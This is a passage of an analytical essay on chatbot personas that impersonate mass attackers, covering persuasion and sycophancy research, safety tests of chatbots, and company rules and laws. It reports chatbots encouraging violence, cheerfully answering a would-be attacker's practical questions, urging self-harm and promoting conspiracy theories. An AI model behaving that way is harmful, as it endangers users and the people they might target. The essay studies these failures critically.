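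Sycophancy may also do harm by replacing a more useful reply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary chats with a model moved people's leanings towards the middle, whichever way they first leaned, while more sycophantic chats left them roughly unchanged. An attacker persona that only agreed with a user might therefore make him no angrier, but deprive him of a conversation that could have calmed him.

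Nobody appears to have measured whether attacker personas agree with their users more than other chatbots do. A character whose profile offers "empathetic support" probably agrees often, while one that plays a contemptuous killer might insult the user.

### What lowering a threshold means

Langman thought that even an indifferent reply might lower the threshold for violence. Futurism's reporters met such indifference on Character.AI, where their explicit statements that they wanted to attack a school didn't trigger the platform's safeguards.

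Langman also said that a chatbot is "not going to cause them to do it", which may sound like a contradiction. Suppose that each person has some inclination to attack, m, and acts only if it exceeds a threshold, θ. If encouragement lowers the threshold by δ, it changes the behaviour only of people for whom

θ − δ < m ≤ θ

If someone is inclined enough to attack after a chatbot's reply but would not have attacked without it, the reply is a cause in the everyday sense. The reply makes no such difference for people with less inclination, who remain harmless, or for people with more, who would have attacked anyway. Langman's claim makes sense if he means that a chatbot can't create the inclination.

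A small change in the threshold could have a large relative effect. Imagine that inclination follows a bell curve, with the threshold set so that 1 person in 2.2 million exceeds it, roughly the rate of school shootings among American students. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the proportion to 1 in 1.3 million. The risk would be two-thirds higher, although most psychology experiments are too small to detect a shift of that size. Even so, it would mean only about one more attacker for every three million users. (Nobody knows whether inclination to kill follows a bell curve so far from the average, or whether a persona would affect every user equally.)

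### Acting out an attack

A user can also role-play an attack with a chatbot. Repeated rehearsal might make the act feel familiar and wear down the user's reluctance. The closest evidence concerns violent video games, in which players have acted out killings for decades.

Psychologists agree that any average effect of violent video games is small, but disagree about whether it exists or matters. *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior* (Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues, 2010) found an average correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (Ferguson, 2015) put it at 0.06.

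To see what these numbers mean, divide players at the midpoint, both by how much they play violent games and by how aggressive they are. If the two traits follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of heavier players who are also in the more aggressive half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. With no relationship, the share would be 50%. It is 52% at Ferguson's estimate and 56% at Anderson's.

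Researchers disagree partly about what to control for. Boys play more violent games than girls and are also more physically aggressive, so a raw correlation partly reflects sex. Publication bias is another issue. In *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017), Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder reanalysed the data that Anderson's team had collected and concluded that experiments with positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they found that the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small.

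Studies that follow the same children over time can also adjust for how aggressive they were at the start. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants, in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time*, and found a standardised effect of about 0.08 after including all the available controls. But Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no relationship among about 1,000 British teenagers in *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour*. They had published their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable result.

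Even the highest of these estimates is for aggression, not killing. Experimenters typically measure how loud a noise blast someone chooses for an opponent, and survey researchers ask about things like pushing and fighting. In 2020 the American Psychological Association maintained that violent games have a small, reliable association with such aggression, but warned against blaming them for mass shootings.

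Role-play with a chatbot might be worse than a game because the user can type in his own school and the names of his classmates, whereas a game's designers choose the setting and the victims. Playing through an attack on real people is closer to planning one than shooting strangers in an invented city is. But he can't practice aiming and moving through text as he can in a game, and he could imagine the same scene without any software.

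The rehearsal mechanism also requires the user to play the attacker. The school shooting scene that opens Futurism's 2024 article casts the user as a student hiding with a frightened friend. Playing that part is more likely to teach people fear of an attack than willingness to carry one out, if it teaches them anything. Futurism doesn't describe a user rehearsing an attack with an attacker persona, although such a conversation would normally be private.

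### What chatbots say when researchers test them

The test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is the best-known evidence that characters encourage violence. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, researchers sent two messages for each scenario that suggested the user had violence in mind, then two that asked for help with it. They collected 720 responses in late 2025, or 72 per chatbot.

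If each of the seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence was a single response, they make up about 10% of its responses, with a plausible range of 5% to 19%. MobileSyrup quotes a reply, in a "teasing tone", that told a user who was sick of bullies to beat them up. The character was a fighter from a Japanese animated series, not an attacker persona. It also suggested that the user attack a health insurance executive with a "technique", apparently a reference to the fighter's powers. Any combative character might produce such replies, so removing attacker personas wouldn't stop them.

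The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that only 12% of responses across all ten products discouraged the user, a result that matters more given Langman's point about indifference. In one exchange, the user expressed hatred of women and an interest in a man who had killed out of the same hatred. Meta's assistant, which was not playing a character, cheerfully answered his practical questions. A user could take that tone as permission even though the answers contained no encouragement.

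OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Google also said the researchers had tested an older model. The script was artificial, since few people move from a grievance to a request for help in four messages. It might overstate the problem, because CCDH designed the questions to expose failures, or understate it, because safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. The replies quoted in the press are still real failures that show what these products could produce at the time.

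CCDH claims more than its test supports. In a presentation for the group, Kaun (2026) states that such plans "often translate to real-world violence", citing two attacks whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT. Two cases can't show how often a plan leads to violence, because nobody has counted the people who asked similar questions and did nothing.

Wei, Zhang and Tyson ran a larger test on the character platforms themselves for *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They put 5,000 questions to characters on each of 16 platforms, covering 16 kinds of harm, from fraud to toxic language. They used 100 popular characters and 100 others on each platform, and a separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

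On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Character.AI was among the safer platforms but was still less safe than every general-purpose model. Wei and colleagues also found that villains and members of criminal groups were among the least safe characters, with unsafe-answer rates more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Characters who played the user's friend were about four points below it.

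These differences suggest that the platform matters more than the character's role. The gap between character platforms and general-purpose models is 47 points, about three times the 15 points of extra risk found with villain characters. An attacker persona might not count as a villain, since many makers write the attacker as a gentle boyfriend, and compassionate characters gave safer answers than average. Villain characters may also differ from others in other ways, such as whether they produce adult content, so the extra risk may not be caused by villainy.

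The benchmark used a new chat for each question, which makes the results easy to compare but misses anything that develops over a long conversation. It also counts as unsafe some replies that a reader of crime fiction would expect from a villain. Wei and colleagues accept this, and say they don't want to eliminate every unsafe conversation.

Neither the CCDH test nor the NDSS benchmark measured users' behaviour, or whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

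### Whether a persona could dissuade

Conversation can also weaken harmful beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against the theory using facts that addressed their reasons for believing it. In the second of two experiments, average confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

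Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. A single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Facts seem to account for most of the effect, and rapport for much less.

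That is discouraging for the idea of a remorseful persona that talks users out of violence. It would appeal mostly to emotion, and any memories it offered would be invented. A model could correct some false beliefs that help sustain admiration for attackers, such as the belief that a particular killer was only taking revenge on bullies, but it could do so just as well without impersonating him. A wish to hurt people is also not a factual mistake, although factual mistakes may feed it.

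A persona might still have an advantage with users who trust nobody else. An admirer who ignores his teachers might listen to a persona of the attacker, much as stories of people who coped with a crisis may help some suicidal readers. Nobody appears to have tested this with personas. The user could also regenerate an unwelcome reply until he got one he preferred, or switch to another persona of the same attacker.

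Conversation with a model can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants also found the model more collaborative when it was promoting the theory.

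In a later experiment, telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. That rule would be awkward to apply to an attacker persona, which has to invent almost everything it says about itself. A developer could still require the persona to be accurate about the attack and the victims, or stop it from approving of violence while in character.

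### The same words from three speakers

Many of the fears about attacker personas concern encouragement, agreement or long conversations, which users can also get from other chatbots. A thought experiment can help isolate what the attacker's identity adds.

A man who has been brooding over how his colleagues treat him could read the sentence "You have every right to hate them, and I wouldn't blame you for hitting back" in three settings. In the first, one character in a novel says it to another. In the second, a general assistant writes it in reply to his account of his week. In the third, an attacker persona gives him the same reply.

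Let B, A and P be how far the sentence shifts his attitude to revenge when it comes from the book, the assistant and the persona. The persona's total effect is then

P = B + (A − B) + (P − A)

B is the effect of the words alone. A − B is the effect of receiving them as an answer, because the assistant seems to have judged his case, while the novelist knew nothing about his colleagues. Only P − A comes from the attacker's identity. If B, A and P were 2, 5 and 6 points on a 100-point scale, the persona would have moved him by 6 points, but only 1 of those points would come from its identity.

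P − A could even be negative. A man who wants an outside opinion learns little from a killer's approval of violence, since he would expect it whatever he described. Approval from a normally cautious assistant would be more surprising, and he might take it more seriously. But if he wants company more than an opinion, the approval of someone he admires, who acted on the same feelings, could mean more to him than anything an assistant wrote.

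Two experiments hint that a chatbot's identity matters less than what it says. In *Just the Facts*, changing what participants knew about the AI's aims had little effect, although the samples were too small to reliably detect anything but large differences. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot wrote like a person or a machine, and sycophancy had similar effects in both styles. Neither experiment used a speaker whom participants already admired, which is the case that matters for attacker personas.

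The thought experiment also leaves out how often each speaker would produce the sentence. Suppose that the assistant writes something like it in 2% of such conversations and the persona in 20%, and that it shifts attitudes by 5 points in both cases. The average shift per conversation would be

assistant: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points
persona: 0.20 × 5 = 1 point

The persona would do ten times as much harm even though its identity added nothing to the effect of its words. A developer could remove that difference while keeping the character by making the persona's replies as cautious as the assistant's. If identity added a lot, cautious replies would help less, because even a mild remark from an admired killer could influence a user.

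### A study that measures attitudes

Researchers could estimate P − A without exposing anyone to a real killer. They would invent a person who wrecked a former employer's office in revenge but injured nobody, and give every participant the same biography. Each participant would then describe a minor conflict of their own, as in Cheng's experiment, and receive a message about it.

One group would read a printed passage about someone else's conflict, another would get a reply from a general assistant, and a third would get the same reply from a chatbot speaking as the office wrecker. A single model would write the reply before the software assigned a speaker's name to it, so that the wording stayed the same. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used a related design after the July 2024 assassination attempt on a presidential candidate in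 Pennsylvania. It compared an AI dialogue with static information and with a chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The replies should also vary in how far they agree with the participant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides a template: agreeing, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, all given the same instructions on tone. To check that participants noticed the difference, researchers could use the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which separated high- and low-sycophancy chatbots very clearly. If the invented wrecker made replies more persuasive when they agreed with the participant but had no effect when they disagreed, that would suggest people use such a figure to justify what they already want.

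Before and after the message, participants would rate how justified revenge would be, how willing they were to make peace and how much they had in common with the speaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between the assistant and the persona, each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. That is 392 for a difference of 0.2 and 1,568 for a difference of 0.1. With three speakers and three levels of agreement, the smaller difference would require around 4,700 people if researchers averaged over the levels of agreement, and more to test whether they interact. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues analysed nearly 4,000 across their four experiments, so this is ambitious but feasible.

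The study should exclude minors and anyone who reports thoughts of harming people, and it should have a clinician on call in case a participant discloses a threat. Afterwards, researchers should explain the study's purpose and correct any impression that revenge was justified. Experiments that promoted conspiracy theories give some reason to expect the correction to work. After a corrective conversation, participants in those experiments believed the theory less than they had at the start.

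Changed attitudes may not lead to changed behaviour. When Costello and colleagues had models promote a conspiracy theory, people's private belief rose much more than their willingness to post in support of it. The proposed study could test whether a change in attitude affects behaviour by including a harmless choice, such as whether to send a conciliatory message to the other person in the conflict.

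The safeguards would exclude the people who cause most concern, and an invented vandal would have no existing fans. A second study could recruit adults who already talk to attacker personas and ask a random half of them to stop for a few weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that such a study is practical. Its participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks, while a comparison group didn't use one. If support for violence fell among those who stopped, the personas had probably been sustaining it. Researchers would have to check what the participants did instead, because some might spend the time with another character or on forums devoted to the same killer.

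## Company rules and laws on attacker personas

Companies and legislators have had no experiments like these to guide them. Most of the rules that apply to attacker personas were written for other reasons, such as preventing impersonation, protecting children or fighting terrorism. Some rules restrict the figure, so a chatbot can't speak as a killer, whatever it says. Others restrict praise of an attack, whoever expresses it, and others restrict conduct, meaning the use of a service to hurt someone. A persona that presents a Columbine attacker as a gentle boyfriend breaks a rule against the figure and might break one against praise, but it doesn't break one against conduct.

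### Character.AI

Character.AI's written rules already prohibit attacker personas. ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, a page on an independent site that archives company policies, summarises a clause in the community guidelines that bans characters impersonating real people, public or private, without their permission. Because the clause appears to be based on consent, it applies equally to characters that speak as murdered children and, read strictly, to characters of Albert Einstein.

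A second clause prohibits "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence", along with terrorism and extremist ideologies. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* reproduces the wording as it stood in May 2026 and points out that the guidelines encourage bold storytelling without defining where fiction ends. Taken literally, "depiction" would rule out a character who describes the Battle of the Somme. But a persona of a killer who only wants to cuddle depicts no violence, so the impersonation clause fits many fan-made characters better.

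Character.AI can remove content, issue warnings or suspend accounts. It told Futurism that it looks for violations itself, acts on users' reports, and adds the characters it removes to its blocklists. The results have been uneven. When it removed a large group of Harry Potter characters, most of those called "Sirius Black" disappeared, but "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. A filter based on names would miss characters based on killers in the same way, because the killers' admirers know their middle names and nicknames.

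Character.AI restricts access by the user's age. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, saying that it wanted to set a precedent that "prioritizes teen safety", according to Fortune (2025). Its May 2026 terms, archived by ConductAtlas, also give teenagers a narrower set of characters, with filters for sensitive or mature topics. Adults can still talk to any personas that have not been removed. The quickest imitators Langman found were all 14 or 15, so an age limit might cover some people like them, although Character.AI did not introduce it for that reason.

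A new owner may soon be responsible for all of this. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, and that the platform was still running. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

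*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts will transfer. Any attacker personas on the site would presumably pass to the buyer unless someone deletes them first. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

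OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) focus on conduct. The version that took effect in October 2025 prohibits using the company's services for threats, weapons development, or "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". A novelist can ask ChatGPT for a killer's monologue without breaking these rules, but asking for help with an attack breaks them even if the chatbot is playing a part.

Anthropic's usage policy is similar but prohibits promoting violence or violent extremism as well as facilitating them, so it also covers some kinds of praise. Anthropic requires users of its assistant, Claude, to be adults.

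Meta comes closest to a rule specifically about attackers. Its community standards prohibit glorifying, supporting or representing the perpetrators of attacks it has designated as violent events, which include mass killings and attempted ones. They also prohibit sharing material that a perpetrator made about the attack, such as a manifesto. People may still report on an attack, discuss it neutrally or condemn it. The ban on "representing" a perpetrator could cover a persona that never praised anything, although Meta seems to have had accounts and pages in mind. The ban less clearly covers a fictional version that nobody mistakes for the killer.

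Meta also announced controls in 2025 that let parents block their children from chatting with its AI characters, Fortune reported. Like Character.AI's age limit, these controls apply regardless of whom the character represents.

### Incitement and copycat lawsuits in the United States

Companies can delete a persona for any of these reasons because the First Amendment restrains only the government. A law against attacker personas would be much harder to defend.

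In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if

1. the speaker means to bring about lawless action,
2. that action is imminent, and
3. the speech is likely to produce it.

The imminence requirement is strict. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because at worst he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite time. If a persona told a brooding teenager that he would be right to hit back one day, that speech would probably be protected for the same reason. It is also unclear whose intent would count. The persona's maker may never have imagined the reply, the company would not have wanted it, and it is not obvious that a language model can have intent in the legal sense.

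Courts have heard the argument that fiction inspired a school shooting. After a 14-year-old killed three students at Heath High School in Kentucky in 1997, the victims' families sued the makers of a film, several video games and some websites that he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). It found that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that a viewer or player would respond with murder, and warned that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems.

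By contrast, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals, so the ruling is a poor guide to companies that try to prevent such uses. Still, the two cases suggest that a plaintiff who can show assistance has a better chance than one who can show only inspiration.

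Legislators also have trouble proving harm. California once banned the sale of violent video games to minors, partly because of research linking the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), finding that the studies showed correlation at best and that the effects were small. If courts treat a persona's replies as protected speech, a state that banned attacker personas to prevent copycats would have to defend the ban with weaker evidence than California had, since nobody has measured how these personas affect their users.

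### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

It is unsettled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The best-known ruling comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had spent months in intimate conversations with the platform's characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that Garcia's central argument was that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death. She alleged harm to the user himself, and her case did not depend on his having copied anyone.

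The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, among others. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, allowed most of it to proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

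Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a product under ordinary rules about defective products, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In a case about an attacker persona, a family could complain that the app let a child in or had no way of responding to threats. A complaint that the persona had made a massacre sound admirable would be about ideas, and would face the difficulties that defeated the Heath High School families.

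The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A trial judge's preliminary view does not bind other courts, and Conway had left the question of speech open in her own court as well.

In future cases, companies could also raise a defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A user writes a persona's profile, but the company's model writes its replies, and it is unclear whether the law covers those replies.

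States have also sued Character.AI on grounds other than imitation. In a child-safety case brought by Kentucky's attorney general, an October 2026 filing alleged that the company's chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

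An operator must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material out of their chats. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

The law as passed contains no rule about portraying real killers or about violence towards other people. If a user tells a persona of a Columbine attacker that he wants to die, the operator has to point him to a crisis service, but the law doesn't require the operator to do anything if the user says he wants to kill his classmates.

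### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain regulates user-made chatbots more directly. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on services where users encounter content from other users. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom, the communications regulator, said these duties cover platforms where people can create chatbots and make them available to others. Whatever those chatbots generate counts as user-generated content, so the platform has the same responsibility for a persona's reply as for a post a user wrote.

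Ofcom wrote the letter after Garcia's son died and users made chatbots of two dead British teenagers, one of them a murder victim. Neither incident involved an attacker persona.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to take such content down once they know about it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from content that encourages serious violence. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But speaking as a killer is not illegal in itself, so a platform's duties depend mainly on what the persona says.

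Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, publishing a statement that glorifies terrorism can be a crime if the audience could reasonably infer that they should emulate what it glorifies. A public profile celebrating the 2019 Christchurch attack as an example to follow might qualify. Most personas of school shooters would not, because terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The offence also requires a publisher who intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about it, which is hard to apply to a reply that a model generates for one person in private.

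The illegal content duties in the UK's Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share anything with one another. In February 2026 the UK government announced plans to extend those duties to all chatbots.

### Canada and the duty to warn

The Canadian debate since the Tumbler Ridge attack has been about when an AI company should call the police. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to explain why it had banned the attacker's account in 2025 without telling anyone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on reporting threats. An earlier online harms bill, C-63, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It dealt mainly with social media, and its categories of harmful content included incitement to violence.

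OpenAI changed its threshold for referring accounts to the police. It had previously required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and it judged that this account did not meet that test. In a letter to Solomon in late February 2026, the company said its newer criteria allowed for users who never mention a target, a means and a time, and it would have referred the account under those criteria. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. These changes would apply to any worrying conversation, whether or not it mentioned an earlier attacker.

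In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The province wants money for the recovery from the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and a court order for further changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* also reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

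### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Survivors and bereaved families sued OpenAI before the province did. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims at 37. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal who were in the school and who allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Eby blamed the newer suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

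Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, describes the main allegation as negligence in failing to report the chats. To win, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had a duty to report them. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, but a company with hundreds of millions of users is quite different from a therapist. It helps the plaintiffs that OpenAI's staff had read the messages and banned the account. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a call to the police eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

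OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits and argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It points out that the cases involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms regulation and schools.

A failure-to-warn claim rests on what OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so it doesn't require ChatGPT to have influenced her. Some plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT assisted or induced her, but that allegation concerns the chatbot's own replies, not the example of an earlier killer. Her full chat history might show whether earlier killers came up, but British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI has refused to give it to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

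The legal claims in the Florida State University case are also about help and warnings, although the accused man did ask ChatGPT about earlier school shooters. The family of one of the men killed has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the accused man practical help and that the company failed to recognise the danger. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 on the theory that a person who had given the same answers could face charges as an accomplice.

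### Which rules depend on imitation

Sorting the rules by their grounds shows how few of them would be affected if researchers disproved contagion tomorrow.

| Rule or claim | What it restricts | Main ground | Depends on imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's impersonation clause | The figure | Consent | No |
| Character.AI's violence clause | Praise and depiction | Preventing harm | Possibly in part |
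| Character.AI's limits on minors | The user's access | Child safety | No |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Conduct | Preventing violence | No |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Conduct and praise | Preventing violence | Possibly in part |
| Meta's rule on perpetrators | The figure and praise | Preventing real-world harm | Probably in part |
| California's chatbot law | The chatbot's design and replies | Suicide prevention and child safety | No |
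| UK offence of encouraging terrorism | Praise | Preventing terrorism | Yes, where the charge is glorification |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Assistance and silence | Negligence and defective design | No |

The entries for Character.AI's violence clause, Anthropic and Meta are partly guesswork, because a company can ban praise of killers to prevent copycats, to respect victims or to keep advertisers. Meta's ban on manifestos is the strongest sign of concern about imitation, because it matches what No Notoriety asks of newsrooms.

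Even Britain's Terrorism Act does not require prosecutors to prove that glorifying terrorism encouraged anyone. They have to show that the audience could infer that they should copy the glorified act. Parliament assumed that glorifying terrorism is dangerous, so a conviction is not evidence that it leads to imitation.

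## Which restrictions the evidence would justify

A company or a legislature can restrict attacker personas without proving that they cause imitation, and most existing rules have other justifications. But a restriction should still do more good than harm, and some restrictions do much more harm than others. Interrupting a role-play spoils a scene, while a report to the police can put someone in jail. Evidence much too weak to justify reporting users may therefore still justify milder measures.

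### The precautionary argument

Nobody has measured what attacker personas do to their users, so for now, people who want to restrict them have to argue from precaution. They can argue that a copycat attack would be a grave harm, and that society would lose very little if nobody could flirt with a simulated school shooter. If both claims are true, even a small chance of preventing an attack justifies a restriction.

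Let p be the chance that personas lead to an extra attack in a given year, H the harm that attack would do, f the share of such attacks that a restriction would prevent, and C the restriction's yearly cost. The restriction is worthwhile if

p × f × H > C

Suppose that p is 1%, that an attack kills five people, and that a ban would prevent half of these attacks. The ban would then save 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.025 lives a year, or one every 40 years. Many people would accept a ban on those terms if all it cost was the amusement of a few thousand fans. (These numbers are invented, and the true value of p could be zero.)

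The same reasoning seems to justify banning violent films and games. Gizmodo's *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters* says some readers will probably object that nobody has strong evidence against those either. Allen's example of the man who shot President Reagan suggests that p isn't quite zero for films. C is the reason not to ban violent films, since a ban would destroy a large part of cinema. The case for restricting personas therefore depends on how little they are worth, and some are worth more than others.

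A history teacher would lose little if attacker personas were restricted. Most of what such a persona says about itself is made up, so a class that asked about the attacker's motive would get an answer that was plausible but untrue. Court records and survivors' accounts would serve better. Trainers who teach people to recognise warning signs could use a simulated interview, but an invented character would suit them better than a persona based on a real attacker, because they could choose which signs the character shows.

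A complete ban on attacker personas would hinder playwrights and researchers more than other users. A playwright working on a real massacre has to write the killer's lines, and might want to try them out with a chatbot playing the killer. Researchers can't find out whether these personas are harmful if nobody is allowed to run them or study their users. But neither group needs the personas to be on a public platform, where a teenager can find them.

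OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT show how hard it is to make exceptions for good purposes. In April, OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. In October it announced tighter limits, described by Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. ChatGPT will give less detail about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, even where the information is easy to find online, and it will not reconstruct an attack. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

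Ignoring the reason someone gives makes sense because anyone can invent one, as the maker who claimed an educational purpose for personas of school shooters may have done. But a historian comparing several attacks then gets the same answer as an admirer. This drawback is tolerable because people can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to spot warning signs, which is what most classes would need.

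### Stepping out of character

The narrowest policy would apply only when a user says he wants to hurt people. The chatbot would stop speaking as the attacker, make clear that it is software and respond to the user directly. It might ask what has happened, discourage violence and suggest someone he could talk to.

This policy doesn't depend on any claim about contagion. It assumes only that some people who talk about attacking others mean it, and that answering them in a killer's voice is a bad idea. There is good evidence for the first assumption. Mother Jones reports that mass shooters often signal their intentions beforehand, which threat assessment specialists call "leakage". The second assumption is close to common sense, and Langman's worry about tacit permission supports it.

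Developers can train models to respond better. OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context in sensitive conversations, and reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between ChatGPT with and without the summaries. The test measured the quality of the replies, and it is still unknown whether better replies prevent violence.

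The main drawback is false alarms, because characters in role-play often threaten one another. Interrupting a fantasy battle would be annoying but do no lasting harm. A sudden change of voice could also feel like a rejection to a user who trusted the character, so the new reply should continue the conversation rather than just give a helpline number. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat stops any encouragement, but it also closes what may be the only conversation in which the user has admitted how they feel. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches.

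Users could avoid the safeguard by downloading an open model and running it on their own computer, where they decide how it behaves. Few would have a reason to, because the safeguard changes the character only when a user talks about real violence.

### Recommendations and age limits

A platform can also stop promoting attacker personas without deleting them. It would leave them out of homepages, emails and popularity rankings, and stop displaying how many chats each has had. This is equivalent to WHO's advice to keep suicide stories off the front page.

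Character.AI has promoted these characters to children more than once. Besides the homepage recommendation in 2024, the company emailed an account registered to a 14-year-old an invitation to chat with a character based on a recent school shooting, according to Best of AI's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025), which summarises a Futurism report. Someone who follows such a link may never have thought to search for a school shooter.

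Not recommending attacker personas is justified if recommendations bring in users who would not otherwise have come, and if some of those users would be better off without the persona. The first is very likely, since platforms recommend things to get people to use them. The evidence for the second is weak, but it is enough because the restriction does little harm. Makers lose part of their audience, and anyone who wants the persona can still search for it. Few of the users affected would move to open models, because people who never looked for an attacker persona would not install software to talk to one.

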